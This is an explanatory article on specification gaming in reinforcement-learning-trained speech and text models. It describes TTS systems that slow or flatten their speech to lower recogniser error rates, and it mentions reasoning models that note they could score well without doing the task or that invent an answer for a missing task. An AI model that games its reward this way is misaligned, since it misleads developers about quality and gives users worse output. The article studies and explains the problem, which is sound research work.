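# Specification gaming in generative models trained by reinforcement learning: speech, text and the scores they exploit

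## How a model is trained on a score, and how the score can mislead it

Specification gaming is behaviour that scores well on a task's stated objective but is not what the designers intended. It occurs in many kinds of machine learning system, including generative models, which write text or synthesise speech. For these models, the objective is often a score that a computer can calculate for each output, such as how accurately a speech recogniser transcribes a synthetic voice or whether a checking program accepts the answer to a mathematics problem. Developers rely on such scores because training needs far more judgements than people can supply. The score stands in for what people want from the model, and training can raise it while the speech or text gets worse.

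### Imitation and reward

A generative model of this kind produces its output one token at a time. In a language model, a token is a word or a piece of a word. In many recent text-to-speech (TTS) systems, which turn text into audio, a token is a code for a short stretch of sound, and a separate decoder converts the sequence of codes into a waveform. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. The same input can therefore yield different outputs. A TTS model that reads one sentence four times will give four readings, some faster or clearer than others.

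Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that improves behaviour by trial and score. In this field, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in a given situation. A generative model is a policy, and the situation is its input, such as a question or a sentence to read aloud. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats the whole output as a single action.

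Before any reinforcement learning, a model learns by imitation. Developers supply examples, such as web pages, recorded speech or well-written answers, and training adjusts the model's parameters so that each token of an example becomes more probable given the tokens before it. Reinforcement learning uses the model's own outputs, so nobody has to write an ideal answer. The model generates some outputs, a program gives each a score, called the reward, and training makes the tokens of high-scoring outputs more probable and those of low-scoring outputs less probable. In *Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS system*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) explain that in speech systems imitation raises the probability of the training labels, whereas reinforcement learning directly shapes the output to fit a rule or a preference.

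A recording of a person reading a sentence contains pace, pitch and pauses along with the words, and a model trained to copy recordings learns all of these, even if nobody measured them. A reward reflects only what its formula computes, so when training switches from recordings to a reward, the model keeps its pace and pitch only if the reward depends on them or developers add some other restraint.

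Some rewards come from a fixed rule, such as comparing a final answer with the known one or counting the errors in a transcript. Others come from a reward model, a network trained to score outputs, usually from people's choices between pairs of responses. Lambert notes that even a nearly perfectly trained reward model at best correlates with how well a chat model serves its users. Fixed rules are imperfect too. Both kinds of score are proxy rewards, computable quantities that training raises in place of the quality people want.

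### Word and character error rate

A common proxy for good synthetic speech uses automatic speech recognition (ASR), which turns audio into text. In *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text-to-Speech with Large Language Models* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a text-to-speech model generates eight sequences of speech tokens for each sentence, and a decoder turns each sequence into audio. Whisper-large-v3, an off-the-shelf recogniser, transcribes each recording, and a program compares the transcript with the original sentence. In one version of the experiment, the reward depends only on the errors in the transcript.

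The usual count of those errors is the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S is the number of words that the transcript substitutes, D the number it omits, I the number it inserts, and N the number of words in the reference text. If the text is "the ferry leaves at nine" and the recogniser returns "the fairy leaves at", there is one substitution and one deletion in five words, so the WER is 0.4. The character error rate (CER) is the same calculation over characters, which suits languages such as Chinese and Japanese that do not put spaces between words. A perfect transcript has a rate of zero. The rate can exceed 1 because there is no limit on insertions.

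Liu and colleagues point out that CER is insensitive to fluency and prosody (the pitch, rhythm, stress and pausing of speech), and that two recordings with the same CER can differ considerably in quality. CER also doesn't distinguish errors caused by the voice from errors caused by the recogniser, and either may put a wrong word in the transcript. A policy can therefore lower its CER by speaking better or by speaking in whatever way this particular recogniser transcribes best.

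A higher score often comes with better output. After Liu and colleagues trained a TTS model on CER alone, ten native speakers per language rated its naturalness on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating, called the mean opinion score (MOS), was significantly higher than before training in English, Japanese and Korean, but not in Chinese. The English gain was small, from 4.22 to 4.26, but it was a gain in naturalness, which the reward did not measure.

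### From rewards to updates

A reward of 0.9 means little until one knows what the policy usually gets. Reinforcement learning algorithms therefore subtract a baseline, and the difference is the advantage: how much better an output did than expected. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a language model for mathematics, did away with that network by introducing group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO samples several outputs for the same input and uses their average reward as the baseline:

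advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards in the group spread. Training makes an output more probable if its reward is above the group's mean, which gives it a positive advantage, and less probable if its reward is below the mean, which gives it a negative one. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a variant of the algorithm, explains that implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when all the scores in a group are identical.

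When the reward comes only at the end of an output, GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token in it. In a high-scoring reading, the tokens for a crisp consonant get the same advantage as the tokens for the long pause beside it. Features unrelated to the score appear in good and bad outputs alike, so the effects on them should roughly cancel over many groups. But training reinforces features that regularly accompany high scores, even if the designers did not mean to encourage them.

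Most GRPO training includes a KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving its probabilities away from those of the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. The penalty is large when the policy often produces outputs that the reference model would rarely produce. A weight, beta, sets the penalty's strength. Lambert describes a larger beta as holding the policy closer to its starting point and a smaller one as leaving more room to raise the reward. Because the penalty depends on distance from the reference model, it applies to changes that improve the speech as much as to changes that make it worse.

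Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on pairs of outputs for the same input, one preferred and one rejected, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one, again with the reference model as the point of comparison. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, describes it as training from preferences without reinforcement learning. The proxy is still present in the choice of pairs. If a recogniser's error count decides which of two readings is preferred, DPO trains on transcription accuracy just as GRPO would. The original paper left open how excessive optimisation would appear under DPO, and Lambert's textbook counts DPO and its relatives among the methods still prone to it.

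### Four readings of one sentence

An example with invented numbers shows how these parts can combine badly. Suppose a TTS policy reads a fifty-character sentence four times. One wrong character in a transcript gives a CER of 0.02, and the reward is 1 minus the CER.

| Reading | Duration (seconds) | CER | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 0 | 1.00 | +0.03 | +1.34 |
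| B | 5.2 | 0.02 | 0.98 | +0.01 | +0.45 |
| C | 4.9 | 0.04 | 0.96 | −0.01 | −0.45 |
| D | 4.3 | 0.06 | 0.94 | −0.03 | −1.34 |

The mean reward is 0.97 and the standard deviation about 0.022. (This is the population form, which averages the squared deviations over all four readings. The sample form, which divides by three, would give ±1.16 and ±0.39 instead.)

The reward does not include duration, but the slowest reading has the largest positive advantage and the fastest has the largest negative one. Across the four readings, the correlation between duration and advantage is 0.99. The update cannot separate reading A's accuracy from its six-second duration, because both belong to the same sequence of tokens. After the update, the policy is a little more likely to produce slow readings. If the slower readings in the next batch again contain fewer errors, the policy shifts further toward slow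 speech. This can continue until extra slowness no longer improves the transcript or the KL penalty outweighs the improvement. Gao and colleagues mention that this happens in real TTS systems, which have tended to slow their speech during reinforcement learning because slower speech is recognized more accurately.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes the problem worse because it can turn small errors into large advantages. Reading D has only three wrong characters in fifty. If every CER in the table were ten times higher, so that D had thirty wrong characters, the advantages would be the same. If three readings in a group are perfect and the fourth has a single wrong character, the fourth gets an advantage of −1.73, larger in magnitude than any in the table. A good model's remaining errors also tend to be small. When Liu and colleagues scored speech from their two models before reinforcement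 learning, the reward based on CER was already at its maximum in most cases. The policy learns nothing from groups in which every reading is perfect, since all the advantages are zero, so the learning signal comes from groups with an occasional error, which the division magnifies.

Slow readings would still come out ahead without the division. The advantages would be +0.03, +0.01, −0.01 and −0.03, and they would count for less beside those from groups with larger differences. Lambert describes the division enlarging small differences in text models too, where questions that nearly all samples answer correctly, or nearly all answer wrongly, receive larger advantages. Some researchers have proposed dropping the division for that reason. The objection is that a hard problem that only one sample out of many solves also produces a group with a small spread, and the policy may have the most to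 learn from such a problem.

### Where the terms come from

A speech model that slows its voice to a drawl because this lowers its CER is an example of specification gaming, also known by the older term reward hacking. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists reward hacking among five practical research problems. It describes the problem as what happens when a designer's written objective has an easy solution that formally maximises it but defeats its purpose. The paper's example is an office-cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess, so it turns off its vision.

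*Specification gaming*, a 2020 post by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind, defined the newer term, "specification gaming", as satisfying an objective's literal specification without achieving the intended outcome, and reported a collection of about sixty examples. In one of them, researchers wanted a robot to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The robot flipped the red block over instead. Usage still varies a little. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) notes that some writers keep "reward hacking" for what happens during training, while others apply it to any exploitation of a scoring function. In the broader use, it is a synonym for "specification gaming".

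Krakovna and colleagues locate the fault in the specification of the task rather than in the learning algorithm. By the standards of algorithm design, the flipped block is a success, since the algorithm found an easy way to earn the reward. GRPO also behaved correctly in the example of the four readings. A weak algorithm may miss a loophole and end up closer to what the designer intended than a better one that finds it, so the specification has to improve along with the algorithm.

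The general principle behind these cases is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Amodei and colleagues apply it to their cleaning robot. The amount of bleach a cleaner uses may ordinarily be a fair measure of how much cleaning gets done, but a robot rewarded for using bleach can pour the bottle down the drain.

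The same argument applies to speech. A low CER may well go with clear and pleasant delivery in ordinary recordings, but checking the correlation on those recordings doesn't guarantee that it will hold for the speech a policy produces after thousands of updates towards a lower CER, some of which may be unlike anything in the sample. Lambert calls the typical result over-optimisation, in which quality improves along with the proxy for a while, then declines as the proxy continues to rise. On that account, the better listener ratings that Liu and colleagues obtained are consistent with the slowing that Gao and colleagues describe. A proxy can be helpful early in training and harmful later, or improve one quality while harming another.

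### Gaming, error and lack of skill

Much bad output is plain error rather than gaming. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues count an action as gaming only if the developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly. A TTS model that mispronounces a surname meets only the first condition, because the mistake makes the transcript wrong and lowers the reward, so further training works against it.

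A model can also score low because it lacks skill. If it saw few long sentences in training, it may lose its place in every long sentence it reads, and then reinforcement learning has no good sample to reinforce. Amodei and colleagues separate failures caused by poor data or a weak model from those caused by a wrong objective, which leads to bad results even with perfect learning and unlimited data. More data and a larger model are reasonable remedies for lack of skill, but they may do nothing against gaming, or may help the policy find the loophole sooner.

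Gaming a score can require skill. In one test by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, a model works through a set of tasks at a command line, but the file that should describe one of the tasks is empty. The prompt tells the model that the grading program checks only that every task has an answer in the right format. Inventing an answer to the missing task counts as gaming. Some of the models made too little progress in this environment before reinforcement learning for the exploit to be possible. A low rate of gaming in a weak model is therefore poor evidence that its training objective is sound.

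Overfitting is the related problem most easily confused with gaming, because both produce a misleadingly good score. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and worse on new ones by the same measure. In over-optimisation, Lambert explains, the model really does improve on the proxy, but this no longer brings it closer to the goal. The slow voice may have a low CER even on sentences it has never read. In that case, testing it on new sentences with the same recogniser would only confirm the good score. Finding the problem requires a different measurement, such as the length of the recordings or listeners' opinions.

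This explanation does not depend on what a model intends. In the four-readings example, the policy's probabilities changed because four numbers differed slightly, and the policy had no thought of exploiting the score. The word "gaming" suggests cunning, and some reasoning models do write, before they act, that they could get a high score without doing the task.

The definition does require a judgement about what the designers wanted, which is often less clear than it sounds. If a slightly slower reading is easier for people to follow as well as for a recogniser to transcribe, part of the slowing is an improvement, even though nobody asked for it. Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum from welcome novelty to gaming, and concede that there is no objective way to tell them apart. Whether six seconds is too long for the sentence depends on who is listening and why,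 which the reward doesn't take into account.

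## Synthetic speech rewarded for accurate transcription becomes slow and flat

Speech synthesis offers clear cases of specification gaming because a transcript leaves out much of what a listener hears. In the usual training loop, the policy generates speech from a sentence, often copying the voice in a short clip, and receives a high reward if a speech recogniser's transcript has a low word error rate (WER) or character error rate (CER). The sentence itself is the correct transcript, so training can use plain text without recordings of people reading it. Without those recordings, the reward has no reference for how fast or lively the speech should be.

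### Why slow, even speech is easier to transcribe

A recogniser analyses short slices of sound. When a speaker slows down and over-articulates, each consonant and vowel fills more slices and overlaps less with its neighbours. Pauses also show where one word ends and the next begins. People talking quickly drop syllables and run words together, so "did you eat" can sound close to "jeet". Slowing down helps only up to a point, because very slow speech no longer resembles the recordings on which the recogniser was trained.

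Pitch affects the transcript less directly. In English and Korean it mostly conveys emphasis, attitude and the difference between a question and a statement, and the words usually stay the same when spoken in a monotone. A policy can therefore flatten its pitch with almost no increase in CER. Flat speech may even score better, because lively speech sometimes includes a whisper, a squeal or a strong accent that the recogniser transcribes poorly. The problem should be somewhat smaller in Mandarin, where pitch distinguishes words, although a recogniser can infer many of them from context.

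### Early evidence from ByteDance

*Seed-TTS* (2024), a report by the Chinese technology company ByteDance on a family of speech models, is an early account of the problem. The developers used REINFORCE, a simpler relative of PPO, to further train a model that copies a voice from a short clip. The reward favored a low WER and high speaker similarity, which another network scored by comparing the generated voice with the clip.

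Both measures improved. The error rate fell from 2.249% to 1.945% in English and from 1.115% to 1.002% in Chinese. On 400 deliberately hard sentences, full of repeated words and tongue twisters, it fell from 7.585% to 6.423%. Speaker similarity, which has a maximum of 1, rose by about 0.005. Listeners also compared pairs of readings on a scale from −2 to +2, judging how well each matched the clip's voice and expressiveness. Their ratings averaged +0.14 in favour of the trained model, which they preferred in 44.1% of the comparisons, against 30.9% for the other model. This is a small gain, as the report treats differences below 0.1 as insignificant.

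But the developers also observed reward hacking. The model tended to lower its WER by speaking more slowly and clearly, which made it sound less natural, and they write that balancing WER and naturalness takes careful tuning. They give no speaking rates, so the size of the effect is unknown. Their observation is compatible with the listeners' preference, because the listeners judged resemblance to a clip, which the reward partly measured. The listeners also presumably heard a version tuned to limit the slowing.

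The error rates suggest why naturalness was at risk. On the same test sets, the recognisers' error rate on recordings of real people was 2.143% in English and 1.254% in Chinese, and after reinforcement learning the model's rates were below both. Once a recogniser transcribes a synthetic voice more accurately than real voices, ordinary gains in clarity can do little more to lower the error rate. The developers had already noticed, in tests without reinforcement learning, that a lower WER typically went with more "standardized" speech. If the clip had a strong accent or a very expressive delivery, a low WER usually meant that the model had toned it down.

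*Seed-TTS* tested pace directly with a separate version of the model that accepts a chosen duration, but the result is ambiguous. WER stayed between 2.0% and 2.2% at speed rates from 0.7 to 1.0, then rose to between 2.6% and 3.1% at rates from 1.1 to 1.3. The caption attributes the rise to excessive speed, but the text defines the rate as a multiplier of the original duration, which would make 1.3 the slowest setting. If the caption is right, rushing causes errors, but slowing below a normal pace barely reduces WER on average. Slow speech would then increase the reward mainly on sentences that the model would otherwise rush or garble.

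### A Korean voice loses its melody

Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of flattened speech in *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*. They were building a Korean voice for call-centre conversations. They started from Llasa-1B, an openly available text-to-speech model, and trained it by imitation on about 36,000 hours of Korean speech, then on 18 hours of one woman's side of conversations with customers. They then applied GRPO to this baseline, using 1.6 million text prompts.

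Their reward combines two measurements. One is the CER, written c. The other is the average negative log-likelihood, written ℓ, which is low when the recogniser assigns a high probability to the correct text. It can distinguish two readings with perfect transcripts if the recogniser was nearly certain of one and unsure of the other. Two formulas put the measurements on a scale from 0 to 1:

U_c = 1 − tanh(τ_c × c)

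U_ℓ = exp(−ℓ / τ_ℓ)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1, so a perfect transcript gives a U_c of 1 and a very bad one gives a value near 0. The constants τ_c and τ_ℓ set how quickly the two values fall. The reward is the weighted harmonic mean of the two:

R = 1 / (0.6 / U_c + 0.4 / U_ℓ)

A harmonic mean gives extra influence to the lower value. If U_c is 0.9 and U_ℓ is 0.3, the reward is 0.5, whereas an ordinary weighted average would give 0.66. A reading must therefore do well on both measurements to earn a high reward. But both depend on the recogniser, so pitch and phrasing affect the reward only if they change its output.

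The test used 50 sentences from real calls. Twenty-seven people cast 596 votes in blind comparisons, choosing which of two readings had the more natural pitch and flow or calling a tie. The researchers converted the votes into Elo ratings, which were devised for chess. The gap between two ratings predicts how often one side will win.

| Model | CER (%) | Listener rating |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.90 | 1150.1 |
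| GRPO, transcription reward | 2.20 | 753.7 |
| GRPO, speaker similarity added | 42.63 | 878.7 |
| DPO, round one | 5.80 | 1096.5 |
| DPO, round two | 3.60 | 1190.1 |
| DPO, round three | 3.30 | 1064.2 |

GRPO cut the CER by about a quarter, but the listener rating fell by 396 points. Under the usual Elo formula, that gap means listeners would choose the baseline about 91% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. The voice with the lowest CER had the lowest rating of all nine rated systems, including three commercial services.

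Shin and colleagues attribute the drop to monotony. They plotted the distribution of the voice's fundamental frequency, which listeners hear as pitch, and found less variation after GRPO, though they did not quantify the difference. They held speaking rate fixed, so the comparison does not show whether the voice had also slowed. The evidence for slow speech therefore comes from a different system than the evidence for flat speech.

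The paper gives no KL coefficient for GRPO, and its description of the training does not mention a KL penalty. Readers cannot tell whether the policy's speech became flat despite such a penalty or because there was none.

### Two attempts to improve the voice

In a further run, Shin and colleagues tried to counter the monotony by adding speaker similarity to the reward. Similarity received a fifth of the weight, and CER kept half. Similarity scores rose, but the CER reached 42.63%. After speaking the text, the model often failed to produce the end-of-utterance token and kept making sound. A CER this high would result if the recogniser transcribed that sound as extra characters.

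The endless speech looks more like a breakdown of training than a successful exploit, unless the scoring program ignored the extra audio during training. Gaming requires a high score, and endless speech should have lowered the CER part of the reward. The researchers nonetheless suggest that the policy had partially "hacked" the objective. Listeners still rated this voice above the monotone one, at 879 against 754.

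The other attempt replaced the automatic score with human judgement. In each of three rounds of DPO, the current model generated readings and people gave 200 preferences between pairs of them. Each round used the previous round's model as the reference, so the policy could move further from the baseline each time.

Only round two beat the baseline, with a rating of 1190 against 1150. Rounds one and three scored 1097 and 1064, and all three rounds had a higher CER than the baseline. A 40-point lead implies that listeners would choose the round-two voice over the baseline about 56% of the time, and if the votes were spread evenly, each system took part in only about 130 comparisons. Chance could easily produce a lead of that size, but it is not a plausible explanation for the 396-point fall under GRPO.

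Shin and colleagues describe DPO as restoring the prosody that GRPO had suppressed. But the DPO models are named after the baseline, which suggests that they started from it and had no lost prosody to recover. If so, the experiment shows that a few hundred human preferences can avoid the collapse and perhaps slightly improve a good voice, but it did not test whether they could repair a voice that had already gone flat. Shin and colleagues attribute the decline after round two to the preferred and rejected readings becoming too similar for the policy to learn much from them.

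### A reward for staying near the median duration

Gao and colleagues, at the Chinese company Alibaba, addressed the slowing with a reward for duration. For a reading of length d in a group whose median length is m, it is:

duration reward = −|d − m| / m

A reading of median length gets zero, and one that is 20% longer or shorter gets −0.2. In the earlier example of four readings, the median is 5.05 seconds. The paper does not give relative weights for the duration reward and recognition accuracy, so the table below adds the two with equal weight.

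| Reading | Duration (seconds) | Duration reward | Total reward | Advantage before | Advantage now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | −0.19 | 0.81 | +1.34 | −0.84 |
| B | 5.2 | −0.03 | 0.95 | +0.45 | +1.13 |
| C | 4.9 | −0.03 | 0.93 | −0.45 | +0.85 |
| D | 4.3 | −0.15 | 0.79 | −1.34 | −1.14 |

The slowest reading, A, goes from the largest positive advantage to a negative one, even though its transcript is perfect. The correlation between duration and advantage drops from 0.99 to 0.04, so the policy no longer learns to speak slowly from this group.

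The weakness is that the standard comes from the policy's own readings, so the duration rewards don't change when the whole group slows down equally. If training had already made every reading 50% longer, A would last 9 seconds and D 6.45, but the median would also rise by 50%. Because the formula divides by the median, all four duration rewards would stay the same. Using the median also doesn't entirely prevent a slowdown from developing. B and C are equally far from the median, but B, the slower of the two, is more accurate and gets the larger advantage. If that pattern recurs across many groups, the median can creep upwards.

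Gao and colleagues trained CosyVoice2, an open text-to-speech model, with eight readings per group and a KL coefficient of 0.1. They tested the duration reward only in combination with sample filtering and a second training signal that is passed back through the recogniser.

| Training | Chinese WER (%) | Chinese similarity | English WER (%) | English similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.280 | 77.64 | 6.074 | 70.87 |
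| GRPO, recognition reward | 3.710 | 77.26 | 5.974 | 70.26 |
| Combined method, recognition reward | 3.381 | 76.73 | 5.401 | 69.97 |
| Duration reward added | 3.330 | 77.37 | 5.279 | 70.41 |
| Diversity reward also added | 3.414 | 77.11 | 5.579 | 70.05 |

Adding the duration reward improved all four numbers. The researchers report that it also kept the speech from slowing, but they give no durations or speaking rates. The lower error rates are a little surprising, since slower speech was supposed to be easier to transcribe. A possible explanation is that penalizing unusual length also discouraged failed readings, because the researchers found that some samples repeated tokens and never stopped.

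The diversity reward was meant to make the speech more expressive. It favours readings that differ from others in their group and vary more in pitch. Error rates rose slightly when the researchers added it, but they report that this version did best in subjective evaluation, for which they give no scores. If the result holds, it agrees with the Korean findings, since people preferred a livelier voice that was somewhat harder to transcribe.

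Every method beat the starting model during the first 1,000 training steps, but plain GRPO deteriorated rapidly after about 1,500, despite the KL penalty. This seems to differ from the Korean case, in which the CER stayed improved while the voice got worse. Here the results that the researchers were tracking got worse, so an ordinary check of the error rate should have caught the problem.

### Systems that report no loss of quality

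*Evaluating and Rewarding LALMs for Expressive Role-Play TTS via Mean Continuation Log-Probability* (2026) states that training for accurate content alone typically makes speech flat and unexpressive. Speech can also become slow when the reward does not come from a speech recogniser. In *Imitation Learning for Elder-Facing Speech Synthesis* (2026), a reward model trained on experts' slow delivery led to drawn-out speech with too many pauses, which older listeners rated among the worst.

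Other developers have rewarded accurate transcription and reported no such harm. The most informative case is Audio8-TTS, which Cai, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *Training a Compact, Strong, and Realistic Text-to-Speech Model*. One stage of its training used GRPO with rewards for low WER and speaker similarity. The mean error rate across nine languages fell from 5.41% to 5.01%, and listeners in a blind study gave similar ratings to the models from before and after this stage. They should have noticed a collapse like the Korean one but might have missed a small loss, and the paper gives neither the ratings nor the number of listeners.

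The recognition reward did not make Audio8-TTS sound better to listeners either. Listeners' ratings rose substantially only after a further training stage added a reward model that compares each reading with a human recording of the same sentence. That model had learned to give lower scores to readings with missing pauses, which could favour longer readings, so Cai and colleagues added a penalty for exceeding the recording's duration by more than 35%. Because the limit comes from the recording, the penalty can still favour shorter readings when every reading in a group is too long. Duration stayed within 6% of its initial value on their evaluation set.

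Listeners also rated ClariCodec, a codec that compresses speech for very slow connections such as satellite links, before and after training with a WER reward. In *Optimising Neural Speech Codecs for 300 bps Communication Using Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that the reward cut the codec's error rate from 4.64% to 3.55%, while its MOS rose from 3.98 to 4.06. The listening test used only 20 recordings, with five listeners for each. More importantly, a codec reproduces existing speech, so it cannot slow the delivery, and a second training objective kept its output close to the original sound. The result shows that a WER reward need not harm speech when other constraints fix the timing and much of the sound, but a TTS model working from text is not constrained in this way.

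The remaining reports could not have detected flat prosody. In *JoyAI-Voice 2.0* (2026), the retailer JD.com rewarded low WER and speaker similarity, with no term for pace or pitch variation, and reached an average WER of 2.51% on the *Seed-TTS* test sets. The report evaluates voice copying only by these two measures, and a monotone copy of the right voice could do well on both. In its *TTS-1 Technical Report* (2025), the speech company Inworld rewarded the same two measures and an automatic estimate of audio quality. Reinforcement learning cut the smaller model's average WER from 7.9% to 6.3%. Inworld's listeners compared the finished models with each other and with competitors' products, but not with the versions from before this training.

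The same gap appears in *M5-TTS* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a compact model. GRPO lowered the model's English WER from 3.60% to 2.91%, with a small KL coefficient of 0.01. In an automatic evaluation of naturalness, the final model beat a rival in about 85% of comparisons. This evaluation did not compare the model with its own earlier version, so it cannot show whether reinforcement learning made the voice more or less natural. The reward included a check on pause length, which should limit slowing through longer pauses but not through stretched vowels.

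In *Tenlai-TTS 2.0*, Gao, Ren and colleagues (2026) went furthest in measuring delivery. Their reward favors matching the clip's speaking rate and penalizes abnormal duration and silence. Reinforcement learning reduced the English word error rate from 1.27% to 1.08%. They also correlated the final model's pace and pitch with the clip's across many recordings. But the pace correlation would stay the same if every reading slowed by 20%, and they measured pitch as each recording's median, which a monotone voice can match perfectly. They did not run a listening test.

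A separate experiment in *Tenlai-TTS 2.0* shows a trade-off between accuracy and delivery, much like the one ByteDance's developers had described, but without any further training. The model has a setting that controls how strongly its conditioning guides generation. Raising it from 0.5 to 2.0 lowered the WER from 7.07% to 5.46% on a set of expressive clips, but also lowered the correlation between the pace of the clip and the pace of the output from 0.866 to 0.715.

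All of these systems except the codec combined speaker similarity with recognition accuracy, as did *Seed-TTS*, and none of the papers reports speech that fails to stop. The breakdown that Shin and colleagues saw therefore probably had more to do with their particular model or training settings than with similarity rewards in general.

The study by Liu and colleagues is the closest comparison with their main result. Its full reward used the same harmonic mean, weights and recogniser, and listeners rated CosyVoice2 higher in all four languages after training with it. Liu and colleagues also trained Llasa-1B, the base model for the Korean voice. Its English WER fell from 4.95% to 2.17%, but listeners' ratings of its naturalness did not improve significantly. The researchers left the reason to future work.

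Several differences between the studies could explain why one group heard improvement and the other heard monotony. Liu and colleagues used 4,000 sentences, one four-hundredth of the Korean number, and a KL coefficient of 0.1. The architecture may also matter. Llasa's tokens carry acoustic detail, so training can change the sound of the voice directly, whereas CosyVoice2 leaves much of that detail to a separate component that GRPO did not alter. Because the studies differ in all these respects, comparing them cannot isolate the cause. *Pronunciation-Oriented Reinforcement Learning for Japanese Text-to-Speech with Kana-Domain ASR Rewards* (2026) makes a more controlled comparison, between two Japanese training runs that differ only in the recognition reward.

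## A pronunciation reward that doubled the length of Japanese speech

Zhu, Liu and colleagues at the Tokyo company SB Intuitions describe the two Japanese training runs in *Pronunciation-Oriented Reinforcement Learning for Japanese Text-to-Speech with Kana-Domain ASR Rewards*. One run rewarded a low CER on ordinary written transcripts. The other used a reward that compared the sounds of the words, which is closer to what the researchers wanted. The sound-based reward corrected more mispronunciations, but without a KL penalty it also made the average output more than twice as long. Neither reward measured the length of the speech, so measuring pronunciation more precisely did not prevent the increase.

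### Why a Japanese transcript hides mispronunciation

Japanese mixes kanji, which stand for words or parts of words, with kana, which spell out sounds. Most kanji have several readings, and the right one depends on context. For example, 出 is read *shutsu* in 出発 ("departure") but *sui* in 出納 ("receipts and payments"). *Sarashina2.2-TTS* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the report on the model used in both runs, counts 4,378 readings for the 2,136 kanji on the official regular-use list, including twelve for 生 alone. TTS models tend to replace rare readings with common ones. Before reinforcement learning, this model got the *sui* reading of 出 wrong in 12 of 15 attempts.

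Ordinary CER can miss such mistakes. The word 今日 is pronounced *kyō* when it means "today" and *konnichi* when it means "these days", but a recogniser transcribes both as the same two characters. A recogniser may also correct a mispronounced word from context. In a sentence about bookkeeping, for example, it may transcribe a garbled *suitō* as 出納. In both cases the transcript is perfect, so the policy receives the full reward.

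A learner using a language-teaching app may say something close to "sheep" and see "ship" on the screen. In *When Speech Recognition Gets Too Helpful for Language Learning*, Park (2026), who works on such an app, attributes this to the way recognisers work. They combine the sound with strong expectations about what people usually say, and many of the transcripts used to evaluate them have had hesitations and slips removed.

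Alderete, Hui and Mohan (2025), in *Evaluating ASR robustness to spontaneous speech errors*, measured the effect in WhisperX, a transcription system built on Whisper, using 5,300 slips of the tongue from English podcasts. When a speaker mispronounced a word, the system wrote the intended word 81% of the time and the sounds spoken only 2% of the time. When the speaker said a different word, the figures were 43% and 31%. These numbers are approximate because the program that sorted the transcripts was about 85% accurate in a spot check, but that could hardly explain the gap between 81% and 2%. Human slips in English differ from a synthetic voice's misreadings in Japanese, but the same kind of repair would hide both.

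CER can also count errors where there are none. The verb *okonau* ("to carry out") has at least three accepted spellings, and if the recogniser picks a different spelling from the one in the script, correct speech gets a lower reward. On 5,000 test sentences, the finished model in *Sarashina2.2-TTS* had an ordinary CER of 8.02%, but only 2.91% when the comparison used kana. Other languages have a similar problem with rare words. Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Verifier's Floor*, found that a recogniser missed between 33% and 67% of very rare words even in recordings of people. In one English collection, checking with two more recognisers cut the apparent error of synthetic speech on very rare words from 10–13% to 3–5%, counting only words that at least one recogniser could identify.

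### A reward computed on sounds

Zhu and colleagues replaced the ordinary transcript with one in kana. Their recogniser is a version of Whisper retrained to write only kana, and every training sentence comes with its correct kana reading. If e is the character error rate between the two kana strings, the reward is:

r = 1 − tanh(3e)

The reward is 1 for a perfect transcript, 0.71 for an error rate of 10% and about 0.10 for an error rate of 50%. The formula therefore separates good recordings from slightly flawed ones but barely distinguishes among bad ones. The comparison run used the same formula with ordinary CER from the standard version of Whisper. The kana recogniser's own error rate on real Japanese recordings was 0.979%.

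The policy has half a billion parameters and produces 25 speech tokens per second of audio. Training changed only the policy, not the components that turn tokens into sound. The 129,965 training sentences covered 4,362 kanji readings, with up to 30 sentences for each, and their wording made clear which reading was correct. The policy generated 16 recordings for each sentence, each capped at 750 tokens, or 30 seconds. The KL coefficient, beta, was 0.04 in the main runs.

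The researchers had 13,095 sentences that native speakers had checked. They used a fifth of them to choose the best checkpoint and the rest for the test. Each sentence contains one target kanji, and the main measure counts errors only in the sounds of that kanji. A second kana recogniser, which had a different design and was not used in training, scored the same recordings.

| Model | Target-reading error (%) | Target-reading error, second recogniser (%) | Kana CER, whole sentence (%) | Ordinary CER (%) |
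|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.77 | 16.69 | 4.59 | 6.08 |
| Further imitation on targeted examples | 7.61 | 13.77 | 3.38 | 5.20 |
| GRPO, ordinary CER reward | 9.65 | 14.78 | 2.44 | 4.10 |
| GRPO, kana CER reward | 7.17 | 11.52 | 2.19 | 4.15 |

The ordinary reward cut ordinary CER by a third but target-reading error by only a tenth, as one would expect if many of the misreadings did not show up in the transcripts. The kana reward cut target-reading error by a third and ordinary CER by almost as much as the ordinary reward did. It also reached its best checkpoint after 4,000 steps, compared with 18,000 for the ordinary reward.

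The kana run had 26% fewer target errors than the ordinary run when measured with the recogniser that supplied its reward, and 22% fewer when measured with the second recogniser. Its advantage is therefore unlikely to come mainly from quirks of the first recogniser.

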